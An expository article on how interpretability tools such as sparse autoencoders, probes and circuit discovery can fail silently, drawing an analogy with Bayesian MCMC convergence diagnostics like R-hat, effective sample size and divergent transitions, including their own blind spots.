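# Diagnostics for detecting silent failure of interpretability tools

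## What does it mean for an interpretability tool to fail silently?

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody specifies what those weights compute. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, look for that computation inside the network instead of inferring it from behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the branch, describes a shift from inspecting single neurons by hand to using systematic tools that, by mid-2024, extracted features from models with billions of parameters.

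A *silent failure* occurs when an interpretability tool returns a normal-looking result that is wrong or empty, and nothing in the output reveals the problem. Failures in ordinary software are often easier to notice. For example, a program that cannot open a file stops with an error message. An interpretability tool applied to a network that lacks the structure it is meant to find will usually still return a list of features, an accuracy score or a diagram. A *diagnostic* is a quantity that users compute routinely to warn them of one kind of failure, though passing it does not prove that the tool has worked.

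### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a long vector of numbers called an *activation*. Reading these numbers one at a time reveals little, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions partly overlap. The overlap does little harm when only a few concepts are present at once.

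A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A *feature*, which many papers call a "latent", is one of these directions together with the pattern of inputs on which it is active. A "true feature" is a direction that the model itself uses, and researchers hope that the SAE's features match the true ones. For a sense of scale, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features, or 32 for every dimension of the activation, on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

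The encoder first turns the activation $x$ into one score per feature:

$$p = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$$

A sparsity rule then sets most scores to zero and passes on the rest as feature strengths $z$. ReLU, the oldest rule in common use, keeps every positive score. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest scores. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. These keep a score only if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature. Given the scores 3.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 2.1, ReLU keeps 3.0, 0.4 and 2.1. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps only 3.0 and 2.1, as does JumpReLU if every threshold is 0.5.

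The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the *decoder direction* of feature $j$, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the average of a loss over a large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With ReLU, $S(z)$ is usually the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm). This penalty also pulls the strengths of active features towards zero, so the SAE underestimates them. With JumpReLU, $S(z)$ is the number of active features. Because a count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds with an approximate one. TopK needs no penalty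 because it fixes the number of active features.

Two numbers usually accompany a trained SAE. *L0* is the average number of features active on one token. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean activation for every token. For a given training method and dictionary size, fewer active features typically mean a worse reconstruction, so explained variance is hard to judge without knowing the L0.

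### Probes, saliency maps, circuits and automated interpretation

SAEs find features without a list of concepts to look for, whereas researchers train a *probe* to predict a property they have chosen, such as a word's part of speech, from the activation. A probe is a simple classifier, often linear. High accuracy on examples not used in training shows that the activation carries information about the property.

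A *saliency map* scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by its contribution to the output. Researchers usually display the scores as a heat map over the input.

*Circuit discovery* is the search for the parts of a network that produce one behaviour. The researcher chooses a set of inputs that elicit the behaviour, treats the network as a graph of components and connections, and switches parts of it off, for instance by setting their activations to zero. The *circuit* is a subset of the graph that preserves the behaviour when everything outside it is off. Its *faithfulness* is how closely its outputs match those of the whole network.

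*Automated interpretation* uses a language model to label features. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on failures in this process, points out that SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to inspect. The language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description, which is then scored on how well it predicts where the feature activates.

### Why a failed run still returns an answer

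Most of these tools share one mathematical form, which Méloux and colleagues set out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Each tool has a set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, such as all linear probes or all subgraphs of the network. It has a range of questions about the network that an explanation should answer, and a measure of the error in the answers. Write $L(e)$ for the average error of explanation $e$ over all those questions, and $\hat{L}(e)$ for the estimate of it from the limited data at hand. The tool returns

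$$\hat{e} = \arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \hat{L}(e)$$

In practice, the search returns the best candidate it finds, even if all the candidates are bad. Training an SAE therefore produces a dictionary, training a probe produces a set of weights, and a saliency method ranks some word in the sentence highest. None of these procedures has an outcome that means there was nothing to find.

A low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has recovered the underlying structure the user wants. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the usual loss covers reconstruction and sparsity but not recovery of a particular underlying structure. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation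 perfectly by assigning features densely across the whole space, even though its dictionary would have no structure.

Researchers can check an SAE's features against the true features in synthetic data, but not in a real model, where nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions that differed widely in how often they occurred, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On a language model, a researcher could have measured the explained variance but not the share of true features recovered.

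### Four kinds of failure

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways such a procedure can go wrong, each corresponding to a different weak point in the formula above.

*Estimation error* arises because $\hat{L}$ is only an estimate of $L$, so the result can change with the sample of text, the settings or the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). It also includes errors from missing statistical corrections, and the paper's title refers to an example of these. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, identified brain regions as predicting the emotions shown. Similarly, if an analyst tests 1,000 features that have no relation to some property, each at the 5% level, about 50 will pass by chance.

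In *misspecification*, even the best admissible explanation fits badly, so the minimum of $L$ over $\mathcal{E}$ stays high. For example, fitting a straight line to points on a circle still returns a best line, but that line describes the points poorly. SAEs similarly assume that activations are sums of linear directions. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some models do not represent all their concepts this way.

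*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and more of the same evidence would not single one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The standard circuit test sets all nodes outside the proposed circuit to zero and compares outputs. The circuit with $A$ alone, the circuit with $B$ alone and the circuit with both all pass perfectly. More data does not help, and neither does preferring the smallest circuit, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. Intervening on the nodes does distinguish the circuits. If $A$ is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with $B$ alone predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 instead rules out the circuit with $A$ alone, which leaves only the circuit with both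 nodes. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions would separate the candidates.

SAE dictionaries may fail silently in a similar way. *DECODE* describes pairs of features that split a topic arbitrarily, such as two features that respond to different subsets of mathematical terms with no discernible distinction between the subsets. Each feature looks coherent alone, so checks that examine one feature at a time miss the problem. If a different split would have allowed an equally good reconstruction, the data did not determine the features.

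The fourth kind is a *mismatch between measurement and claim*. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech from a middle layer, and a researcher concludes that the network computes grammar there. The probe only measured whether the information is present. Much of a word's part of speech can be predicted from the word itself, so the information may have come in with the input, and probes can score well even on a network with random weights. The same mismatch can occur in automated interpretation. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a description covering every instance of "stop" earned a high score. The score depended mostly on whether the description covered the feature's activations and hardly on whether it also predicted activations that never happened.

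The failures that SAE users meet do not fit neatly into these four categories. A *dead feature*, one that never activates on any input examined, belongs mostly with estimation error, because the number of dead features depends heavily on the training recipe. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features without countermeasures and 7% in their largest SAE with them. Poor reconstruction may come from misspecification or from a training run that ended far from the best dictionary available. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to another possible source, the encoder, which applies one fixed formula to all inputs and can fall short of the best sparse code for each. Users see only the error of the trained dictionary, and they cannot tell from it which of these causes is responsible.

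A *spurious feature* looks meaningful but reflects the data, the method or chance rather than the model's computation. It can result from estimation error, an arbitrary choice among explanations that fit equally well, or a property of the text that the researcher wrongly attributes to the network. This kind of failure is also the hardest to notice, because no by-product of training reveals it. Researchers can find dead features by counting activations and poor reconstruction by checking the loss, but finding a spurious feature requires a separate comparison.

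### Diagnostics, benchmarks and proofs

A diagnostic evaluates a single run, meaning a particular dictionary trained on a particular layer with particular settings. A benchmark ranks methods by applying them to shared tasks, ideally with known answers. A good rank is a reason to choose a method, but it gives limited assurance about what the method did in a particular run. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic experiment in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of the true features with $k = 20$ and 23.4% with $k = 50$. A benchmark run only at $k = 20$ would not have revealed the low recovery at $k = 50$.

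The argument about nodes $A$ and $B$ proves its conclusion from stated assumptions, which is possible because the network has two internal nodes and the list of candidates has four entries. But no current method gives a certified, complete account of a trained language model's computation, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, lists as an open question when an SAE dictionary is identifiable, even ignoring the order and scale of the features. It also cautions that failing to find a clean feature for a concept does not prove that the model lacks the concept, since the layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset may have been wrong.

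### Why Bayesian computation is a useful comparison

Bayesian statisticians have faced a similar problem for decades. They express what they know about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution, the posterior, which combines prior assumptions with data. The posterior of a realistic model rarely has an exact formula, so software approximates it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates a long sequence of dependent random draws called a chain. A chain that has explored only a small part of the distribution still yields normal-looking averages and intervals.

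The statistical software Stan checks for this by default. Its warnings draw on, among other things, R-hat, which compares several chains with one another, and the effective sample size, which measures how much information the draws carry. According to Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems*, people who move a model to Stan from other software sometimes see new warnings, investigate, and find that the original program had not computed the correct posterior. Those failures had been silent until Stan's routine checks exposed them. The guide advises users not to trust the estimates until they understand the cause of a warning, though a warning does not mean that the estimates are worthless. The checks can also be improved. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) showed in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the traditional R-hat misses certain failures, and they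 proposed a replacement.

The analogy is closest for estimation error. A Stan program and its data define one posterior, so the chains have a single correct target even when nobody can compute it exactly. But several quite different SAE dictionaries may achieve the same lowest loss on the training data, in which case repeated runs have no single target to converge to.

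## How do Bayesian statisticians notice that a computation has not converged?

Statisticians compute both R-hat and the effective sample size from the draws of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), so it helps to know first how MCMC produces those draws.

### How a chain of draws approximates a distribution

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate an unknown quantity $\theta$, such as the effect of a drug. For any value of $\theta$, software can compute $f(\theta)$, the prior probability of that value times the probability of the data given that value. The posterior is $f(\theta)$ divided by its integral over all possible values of $\theta$, but that integral is usually intractable when a model has many unknowns. Statisticians can avoid computing it by drawing random samples from the posterior. The average of the samples approximates the posterior mean, and the range that holds the middle 95%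 of them is a 95% interval.

The Metropolis algorithm, the simplest form of MCMC, needs only ratios of $f$, in which the unknown constant cancels. Hogg and Foreman-Mackey (2017), in *Data Analysis Recipes*, describe one step of it:

1. Propose a new value $\theta'$ by making a random move from the current value $\theta$.
2. Draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1.
3. If $f(\theta')/f(\theta) > r$, move to $\theta'$. Otherwise, record $\theta$ again.

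The chain therefore always accepts a move to a more probable value, and it accepts a move to a value one fifth as probable about one time in five. Wherever it starts, in the long run it spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Early draws still reflect the starting point, so users discard an initial stretch called warm-up. Neighbouring draws also resemble each other, because each is either a short move from the last or a repeat of it.

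### Why one chain is not enough

Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler*, showed that a chain can look stable before it has converged. They used the Ising model, a 100-by-100 grid of magnetic sites that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They measured how strongly neighbouring sites agreed, on a scale where a random arrangement scores about 0 and complete alignment scores 1. One run of 2,000 steps began at a random arrangement and another at complete alignment. Plotted alone, each series seemed to have settled and gave no sign of a problem, but the two had settled at different levels. The distribution they were sampling has a single peak, so the cause was the chains' slow movement, not an unusual shape.

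R-hat turns this comparison into a number. Take $M$ sequences of $N$ draws of some quantity. Let $\bar\theta_m$ and $s_m^2$ be the mean and variance of sequence $m$, and let $\bar\theta$ be the mean of all the draws. The between-chain variance $B$ and the within-chain variance $W$ are

$$B = \frac{N}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\bar\theta_m - \bar\theta)^2, \qquad W = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m^2$$

The mean of $N$ independent draws varies $N$ times less than a single draw, so the factor $N$ in $B$ puts it on the same scale as $W$. A weighted average of the two gives a pooled estimate of the posterior variance, and R-hat is the square root of its ratio to $W$:

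$$\widehat{\text{var}}^{+} = \frac{N-1}{N}\,W + \frac{1}{N}\,B, \qquad \hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\text{var}}^{+}}{W}}$$

Gelman, in *Inference and Monitoring Convergence*, explains that the ratio compares two estimates of the posterior variance. $W$ is too small at first because no single chain has had time to cover the whole distribution, while the pooled estimate is too large if the chains started further apart than typical draws from the posterior. Both approach the true variance as the chains lengthen, so R-hat falls towards 1.

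For example, suppose four sequences of 1,000 draws each have variance 1, and their means are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. The overall mean is 0.125 and the variance of the four means is 0.0625, so $B = 62.5$ and $W = 1$. The pooled estimate is $0.999 + 0.0625 = 1.0615$, and R-hat is its square root, about 1.03. This is below the older limit of 1.1 but above the limit of 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. If the draws were independent, chance alone would move each mean by only about 0.03, so the fourth sequence is clearly wrong. R-hat would exceed 1.1 only if the fourth mean were more than 0.9 standard deviations from the others.

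The pooled estimate is an overestimate only if the chains' starting points are widely dispersed. If all the chains start close together and move slowly, their means agree because none has moved far, so $B$ is small and R-hat is near 1. Gelman advises spreading the starts deliberately. To estimate the proportion of a population that belongs to one of two groups, for instance, one chain could start at 0.1 and another at 0.9. If a distribution may have several peaks, at least one chain should start at each. However, Stan's guide warns that its widely spread default starts can leave chains stuck in unimportant regions. No version of R-hat can reveal a region that none of the chains has visited.

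### How much information the draws carry

Chains can agree and still contain too little information to be useful. The average of $S$ independent draws from a posterior with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{S}$, the *Monte Carlo standard error*. It measures only the error that comes from using a finite number of draws, and is separate from the uncertainty about $\theta$ itself. With dependent draws, the effective sample size (ESS) takes the place of $S$:

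$$\text{ESS} = \frac{S}{1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\rho_t}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws that are $t$ steps apart.

The loss can be large in a first-order autoregressive chain, or AR(1) chain, where each draw is a fixed multiple $\rho$ of the previous one plus independent noise. The correlation at lag $t$ is $\rho^t$, so the denominator is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.9$ the denominator is 19, and 4,000 draws estimate the posterior mean about as precisely as 210 independent draws would. If the posterior standard deviation is 1, the Monte Carlo standard error is about 0.07, but a user who treated the draws as independent would report 0.016.

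That ESS is below the minimum of 400 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. They chose 400 because, in their practical experience and simulations, it typically gives a stable estimate of the Monte Carlo standard error. The chain above would need about 7,600 draws to reach an ESS of 400. Below the minimum, R-hat is also unreliable, because it is calculated from variances that are themselves estimated from the draws.

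Modern ESS estimates also account for disagreement between chains. For the four sequences with means 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, an early formula quoted by Vehtari and colleagues, $MN\,\widehat{\text{var}}^{+}/B$, gives an ESS of about 68, even if the 4,000 draws are independent within each sequence. Adding up separate ESS values for each sequence would give 4,000. In the worst case, where chains are stuck at different peaks of a distribution, the current estimate is close to the number of peaks found.

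### What a limit of 1.1 allowed

*Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences* (Gelman and Rubin, 1992) introduced R-hat as an estimate of how much the estimated distribution might narrow if the simulation continued indefinitely. By that interpretation, an R-hat of 1.1 meant that longer chains could narrow the distribution by only about a tenth. This assumes that disagreement between chains falls steadily. In practice, the chains can all move towards the centre of the distribution early in a run before spreading out again, and Vehtari and colleagues found examples in which R-hat dipped below 1.1 well before convergence.

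Vats and Knudson (2020), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, gave the limit a more concrete meaning. They showed that, when the aim is to estimate a mean,

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{M}{\text{ESS}}}$$

An R-hat of 1.1 therefore corresponds to about five effective draws per chain, far too few for a reliable mean. By the same formula, 1.01 corresponds to about 50. A low R-hat on few draws can also occur by chance, because $B$ depends on only a handful of chain means. In one of their examples, three chains that kept 75 draws each had an R-hat of 1.005, even though the estimated distribution was far from the true one.

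Many researchers have kept using the loose limit. Vats and Knudson sampled 100 papers from 2017 that cited the original method and found that 43 used 1.1, ten used something looser and 12 used 1.01. The manual page for *bayesstats grubin*, a command in the commercial statistics package Stata, gives 1.2 as the limit in the literature and calls 1.1 the more stringent rule. *GIGA-Lens 2.0* (2026), which describes software for modelling gravitational lenses, still uses 1.1. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026) remark in *Sampling the Funnel*, a survey of sampling methods, that adopting 1.01 changes practical conclusions more often than one might expect.

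### How statisticians found and repaired faults in R-hat

R-hat can fail silently itself. Statisticians exposed its faults by constructing chains that had plainly gone wrong and checking whether the value rose.

Drift was one such fault. Suppose four chains all climb steadily from around 0 to around 1. Each has a mean of 0.5, so $B$ is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1, even though no chain has settled. The remedy is to split every chain in half and treat the halves as separate sequences. The early halves average 0.25 and the late halves 0.75. If the variance within each half is 1, this split R-hat is about 1.03.

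Split R-hat still misses some faults, as Vehtari and colleagues showed by simulation. They generated four chains of 1,000 draws, spoiled one of them, and repeated this 1,000 times. In one scenario, the spoiled chain had the right mean but only a third of the variance of the others, as if it had never explored the tails of the distribution. In another, all the chains followed a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails and infinite variance, and the spoiled chain was shifted two units to the right. Split R-hat stayed well under 1.1 in every repetition of both scenarios. It was also near 1 when all four chains sampled the same normal distribution, so a user could not have used it to tell the broken runs from the sound ones.

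The formula explains both results. $B$ depends only on the means of the chains, so a chain with the correct mean and the wrong spread adds nothing to it. With Cauchy tails, a few enormous draws inflate $W$ so much that a shift of two units is negligible by comparison.

To deal with heavy tails, Vehtari and colleagues *rank-normalise* the draws. They pool the draws from all the chains, replace each with its rank, and convert the ranks to the corresponding values from a normal distribution. The largest draw then has the same influence whether it was 10 or 10 million. To detect differences in spread, they also *fold* the draws, replacing each with its distance from the overall median. A chain that is too narrow has small distances, so R-hat can detect the difference in spread as a difference in location. They compute R-hat on both the rank-normalised draws and the folded, rank-normalised draws,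 and report the larger value. This value exposed the spoiled chain in both scenarios.

Vehtari and colleagues also measured how large a fault has to be before each limit catches it, using normally distributed draws:

| Fault | Detected with a limit of 1.01 | Detected with a limit of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All chains share a trend | Trend accounts for 2% or more of the variance | 30% or more |
| One chain has a different mean | Shift of at least a third of a standard deviation | At least one standard deviation |
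| One chain is too narrow (folded version) | Standard deviation below 3/4 of the others' | Below 1/4 |

The effective sample size (ESS) needed a similar correction, because a chain may estimate the centre of a distribution well and its edges poorly. *Bulk-ESS* is the ESS of the rank-normalised draws and applies to the centre. *Tail-ESS* is the smaller of the ESS values for the 5% and 95% quantiles, the ends of a 90% interval. When Vehtari and colleagues sampled 50 Cauchy-distributed quantities directly, the lowest tail-ESS was 34 out of 4,000 draws.

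The repaired version can still miss differences between chains. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2023) combined chains from an exponential distribution with one from a uniform distribution, chosen so that the mean and the average distance from the median were the same in both. The rank-normalised, folded R-hat did not detect the difference. The paper's alternative, *local R-hat*, picks a value $x$, replaces every draw with 1 if it is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise, and computes R-hat on the ones and zeros. If half the draws are at most $x$ in three chains but only a fifth are in the fourth, local R-hat at $x$ is about 1.04. The largest value over all $x$ serves as an overall check, and it detected the difference between the exponential and uniform chains. Moins and colleagues concede that such counterexamples may never occur in practice.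 Local R-hat may be more useful because it lets a user who intends to report a particular quantile check convergence at exactly that point.

The local version is also simple enough for its false alarm rate to be worked out in theory. Moins and colleagues calculated how often it would exceed 1.01 at a given point when four chains have all converged. The rate is 4% when the ESS is 400, 26% when it is 200 and 80% when it is 50. At an ESS of 400, the limit that gives a false alarm rate of about 5% rises with the number of chains, from 1.01 with four to 1.017 with eight and 1.144 with a hundred.

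### Alarms that depend on the algorithm

R-hat and ESS are computed from the draws alone, so they work with any form of MCMC. Some algorithms also give evidence of trouble while they run. Stan uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which replaces the random moves of the Metropolis algorithm with simulated motion. HMC treats the posterior as a landscape in which more probable values are lower, gives the current point a random push, and follows its path in short steps. An exact path would keep total energy constant. If the computed energy changes by more than a set amount, the steps were too coarse for the curvature of the landscape, and the software records a *divergent transition*.

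Vehtari and colleagues illustrate this with a standard example, a model of treatment effects in eight schools. The effects vary around an unknown common mean $\mu$ with unknown standard deviation $\tau$. When $\tau$ is close to zero, all eight effects must be nearly equal, so the posterior narrows like the neck of a funnel. HMC produced many divergent transitions, concentrated at small values of $\tau$. The bulk-ESS for $\tau$ was 67 and the tail-ESS was 82, so those checks also indicated a problem. But the divergences also showed where the sampler was failing, which suggested a remedy. Writing each effect as $\theta_j = \mu + \tau\tilde\theta_j$, where $\tilde\theta_j$ has a standard normal prior, leaves the statistical model unchanged and largely removes the neck. After this change there were no divergences, every R-hat was below 1.01 and every ESS was above 400.

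Different diagnostics detect different faults. HMC software also reports E-BFMI, which compares the energy changes caused by the random pushes with the overall variation in energy. Values below 0.3 suggest that the chain is not reaching the tails of the distribution. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida note that this can happen even when R-hat does not indicate a problem. E-BFMI can also look normal when another diagnostic does indicate a problem. *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors*, a set of worked examples in Stan, includes a regression with more than 400 divergent transitions in each of four chains and E-BFMI values all above 1.8.

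### Which parts of the design matter

Running a computation several times from different starting points shows that the answers differ, but not whether the difference is large. R-hat compares the difference between runs with the variation within each run, so a value of 1.03 has a similar meaning for a model of a drug trial and a model of a grid of magnets. This comparison is harder to make in interpretability because training a sparse autoencoder returns one dictionary, not a series of draws. Two training runs therefore provide a difference between runs but no equivalent of the within-run variation, $W$. A user would have to create that variation deliberately, for example by repeating the analysis on resampled text.

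The check should also cover the quantity that the user will report. Moins and colleagues simulated two chains for a pair of unknowns that were uncorrelated in one chain and had a correlation of 0.9 in the other. Each unknown had the same distribution in both chains, so checking them one at a time could not reveal the disagreement, and anyone who reported the relationship between them would have been misled. Vehtari and colleagues sampled Cauchy-distributed quantities by a more efficient method. Every R-hat was below 1.01, every ESS was above 400, and the quantiles were stable, but the estimated means still varied widely because a Cauchy distribution has no mean.

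Much of the practical value comes from computing the checks automatically. Gelman describes monitoring more than a hundred quantities in a single problem by scanning for large R-hat values, without looking at any graphs. Stan's standard summary table lists R-hat, bulk-ESS and tail-ESS in the same row as the estimate, and interpretability software could do the same. A single Stan command also checks for divergences, low E-BFMI, low ESS and high R-hat, and reports either the problems or that it detected none. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) proved that passing any finite checklist of diagnostics, including this one, does not guarantee convergence.

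A fixed limit spares users from judging each value themselves, and it can vary with the stakes. Stan's guide recommends an R-hat below 1.1 and an ESS above 20 in the early stages of building a model, but an R-hat below 1.01 and 100 effective draws per chain for final results. The warnings are less helpful in telling users what to do when a value fails. A high R-hat does not identify its cause. *The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) points out that chains stuck at separate peaks can disagree in the same way as chains that are only slow. Generic advice can then waste a lot of effort. In *Improve warnings for low ESS*, a discussion on Stan's user forum, one user recalls running models for 64,000 iterations because the warning said that more iterations might help and things seemed to be slowly improving.

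Gelman treated an alarm as a reason to inspect the model. In a study of how the body processes a chemical, two 1,000-step chains looked well behaved separately, but together they had an R-hat of about 5. Running them until they overlapped would have been slow, and an earlier version of the model had converged in fewer than 1,000 steps, so he suspected an error. Each previous alarm in the project had revealed a flaw in the model, a programming mistake or a sampler that needed changing.

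## What can R-hat and effective sample size not detect?

### Chains that agree on the wrong answer

R-hat and the effective sample size (ESS) depend only on where the chains have been, so neither can reveal a part of the distribution that every chain has missed. Matsui Smola showed this with an equal mixture of two ten-dimensional normal distributions. Each had standard deviation 1 in every direction, and their centres were 16 standard deviations apart. Four chains started near the same centre, took 20,000 steps each and never reached the other peak. Over 30 repetitions, the largest R-hat was 1.0023 and the smallest ESS was 4,858, although the chains had missed half the distribution.

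The true mean of every coordinate is 0, but chains confined to one peak give an estimate of about 2.5. With an ESS of 4,858, a user would calculate a Monte Carlo standard error of about 0.014, so the actual error would be more than 170 times the calculated standard error.

A stricter R-hat limit does not reliably reveal that every chain has missed a peak. Vats and Knudson started five chains at one peak of a two-peaked distribution, and after 4,100 steps the chains met a limit of 1.0016, which is much stricter than the usual 1.01. Changing the sampler to propose larger moves fixed the problem, because the chains then crossed between the peaks often and estimated the distribution well. A high ESS adds little reassurance, because it is almost equivalent to an R-hat near 1 when the aim is to estimate a mean.

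An identity in Matsui Smola's paper explains the failure. Let $\delta_i$ be the error of chain $i$, meaning the difference between the distribution it samples and the target, written as a vector. With $C$ chains whose average error is $\bar\delta$,

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\lVert\delta_i-\bar\delta\rVert^2$$

The average squared error on the left equals the error shared by all the chains plus the disagreement between them. Comparing chains uses only the differences $\delta_i - \delta_j$, in which the shared error cancels.

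For example, suppose four chains estimate a mean whose true value is 0. If all four give 2.5, the average squared error is 6.25, but R-hat is near 1 because the chains share the same error. If two give 2.5 and two give −2.5, the average squared error is still 6.25, but R-hat is high because the chains disagree. R-hat is therefore high only in the case where the pooled mean is correct. Comparing the early part of a chain with the late part has the same weakness, because both parts can share an error.

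The identity also matters for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers who train several SAEs with different seeds usually use the same layer, training text, dictionary size and sparsity rule. The runs share any error those choices cause, so comparing the runs cannot reveal it.

### Why no finite list of checks is enough

Matsui Smola proved that no finite number of checks can certify convergence. This holds even if each check compares the chain with the true target and has no measurement error, an advantage that users lack.

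Each check compares the average of some function under the chain's distribution with its average under the target. The proof represents the chain's error after $t$ steps as a vector $\delta_t$ in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each check as a direction $v_i$ in that space. The check passes if the error has no component in its direction. For any checklist $v_1, \dots, v_m$, there is a chain that converges to the target in the long run, and a starting distribution for it, such that at every finite step

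$$\langle v_i, \delta_t\rangle = 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \delta_t \neq 0$$

The proof starts with $m+2$ separate regions that each have positive probability under the target $\pi$, and multiplies the probability density in region $j$ by $1 + s\,a_j$ for a small $s > 0$. The altered distribution $Q$ must still have total probability 1 and match the target on all $m$ averages. These are $m+1$ linear conditions on the $m+2$ numbers $a_j$, so they always have a solution in which the $a_j$ are not all zero.

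Next, take a chain that at each step draws a fresh value from $\pi$ with probability $\rho$ and otherwise stays where it is. If it starts from $Q$, its distribution after $t$ steps is

$$\pi_t = (1-\rho)^t\,Q + \left[1-(1-\rho)^t\right]\pi$$

At every step, the error shrinks but stays above zero, and the chain passes every check. The same chain started from $\pi$ has no error and gives identical readings, so the checks cannot distinguish the two cases.

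Suppose, for example, that the target puts probability 1/3 on each of −1, 0 and 1, and the only check is the mean. Changing the probabilities to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 leaves the mean at 0, so the check passes. Checking the variance as well would expose this change, but with a fourth possible value, some other change would preserve both the mean and the variance.

The theorem makes two mild assumptions, that the target has a probability density and that the vector space is rich enough to give any two different distributions different vectors. It also covers any diagnostic that combines finitely many averages nonlinearly. Even infinitely many checks can miss an error. For example, for points on a circle, checking the average of $\cos(jx)$ for every whole number $j$ does not detect an error proportional to $\sin x$.

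However, the proof constructs the chain and its starting point for a particular checklist. It shows that undetected failures are always possible, not that they are common. The error in the constructed chain also soon becomes negligible. The theorem covers only checks that the user fixes in advance, not ones fitted to the same draws. It does not cover a comparison over all functions at once, but that comparison requires knowing the target's averages, for instance from independent draws, and a user who had those would not need MCMC.

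### What well-chosen checks can achieve

The same paper also asks how large the undetected error can be. The answer depends on an assumption that the error does not lie too heavily in directions where the target barely varies. Rank the directions by how much the target varies along them, and let $\lambda_j$ be the variance along the $j$-th. The best $m$ checks then monitor the first $m$ directions, and the worst error they can leave undetected is

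$$R\,\lambda_{m+1}^{\,r}$$

where $R$ limits the overall size of the error and $r$ describes how strongly the error avoids the low-variance directions. For one of the paper's test cases, a uniform distribution on a circle, this works out at about $1.1R/(m+2)$ for even $m$. Eight checks limit the undetected error to $0.11R$, and reducing it by another factor of ten takes 98 checks.

Users rarely know these directions, but they do know the sampler. Some components of the error fade much more slowly than others as a chain runs. If each step multiplies one component by 0.99 and another by 0.9, then after 100 steps 37% of the first remains but less than 0.003% of the second. MCMC users have long believed they should monitor the slow components. Matsui Smola proved that, late in a run, monitoring the $m$ slowest components is almost as good as the best possible choice of $m$ checks. The proof requires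 a reversible sampler, a clear gap in speed between the monitored components and the rest, and a starting distribution that is not too far from the target.

Users must estimate the slow components from long trial runs. For one dataset, making the trial runs four times longer cut the angle between the estimated and true directions from 56 degrees to 5. The method would not have helped in the experiment with two peaks, because the slowest component there is the movement of probability between the peaks, and trial runs confined to one peak provide no information about it.

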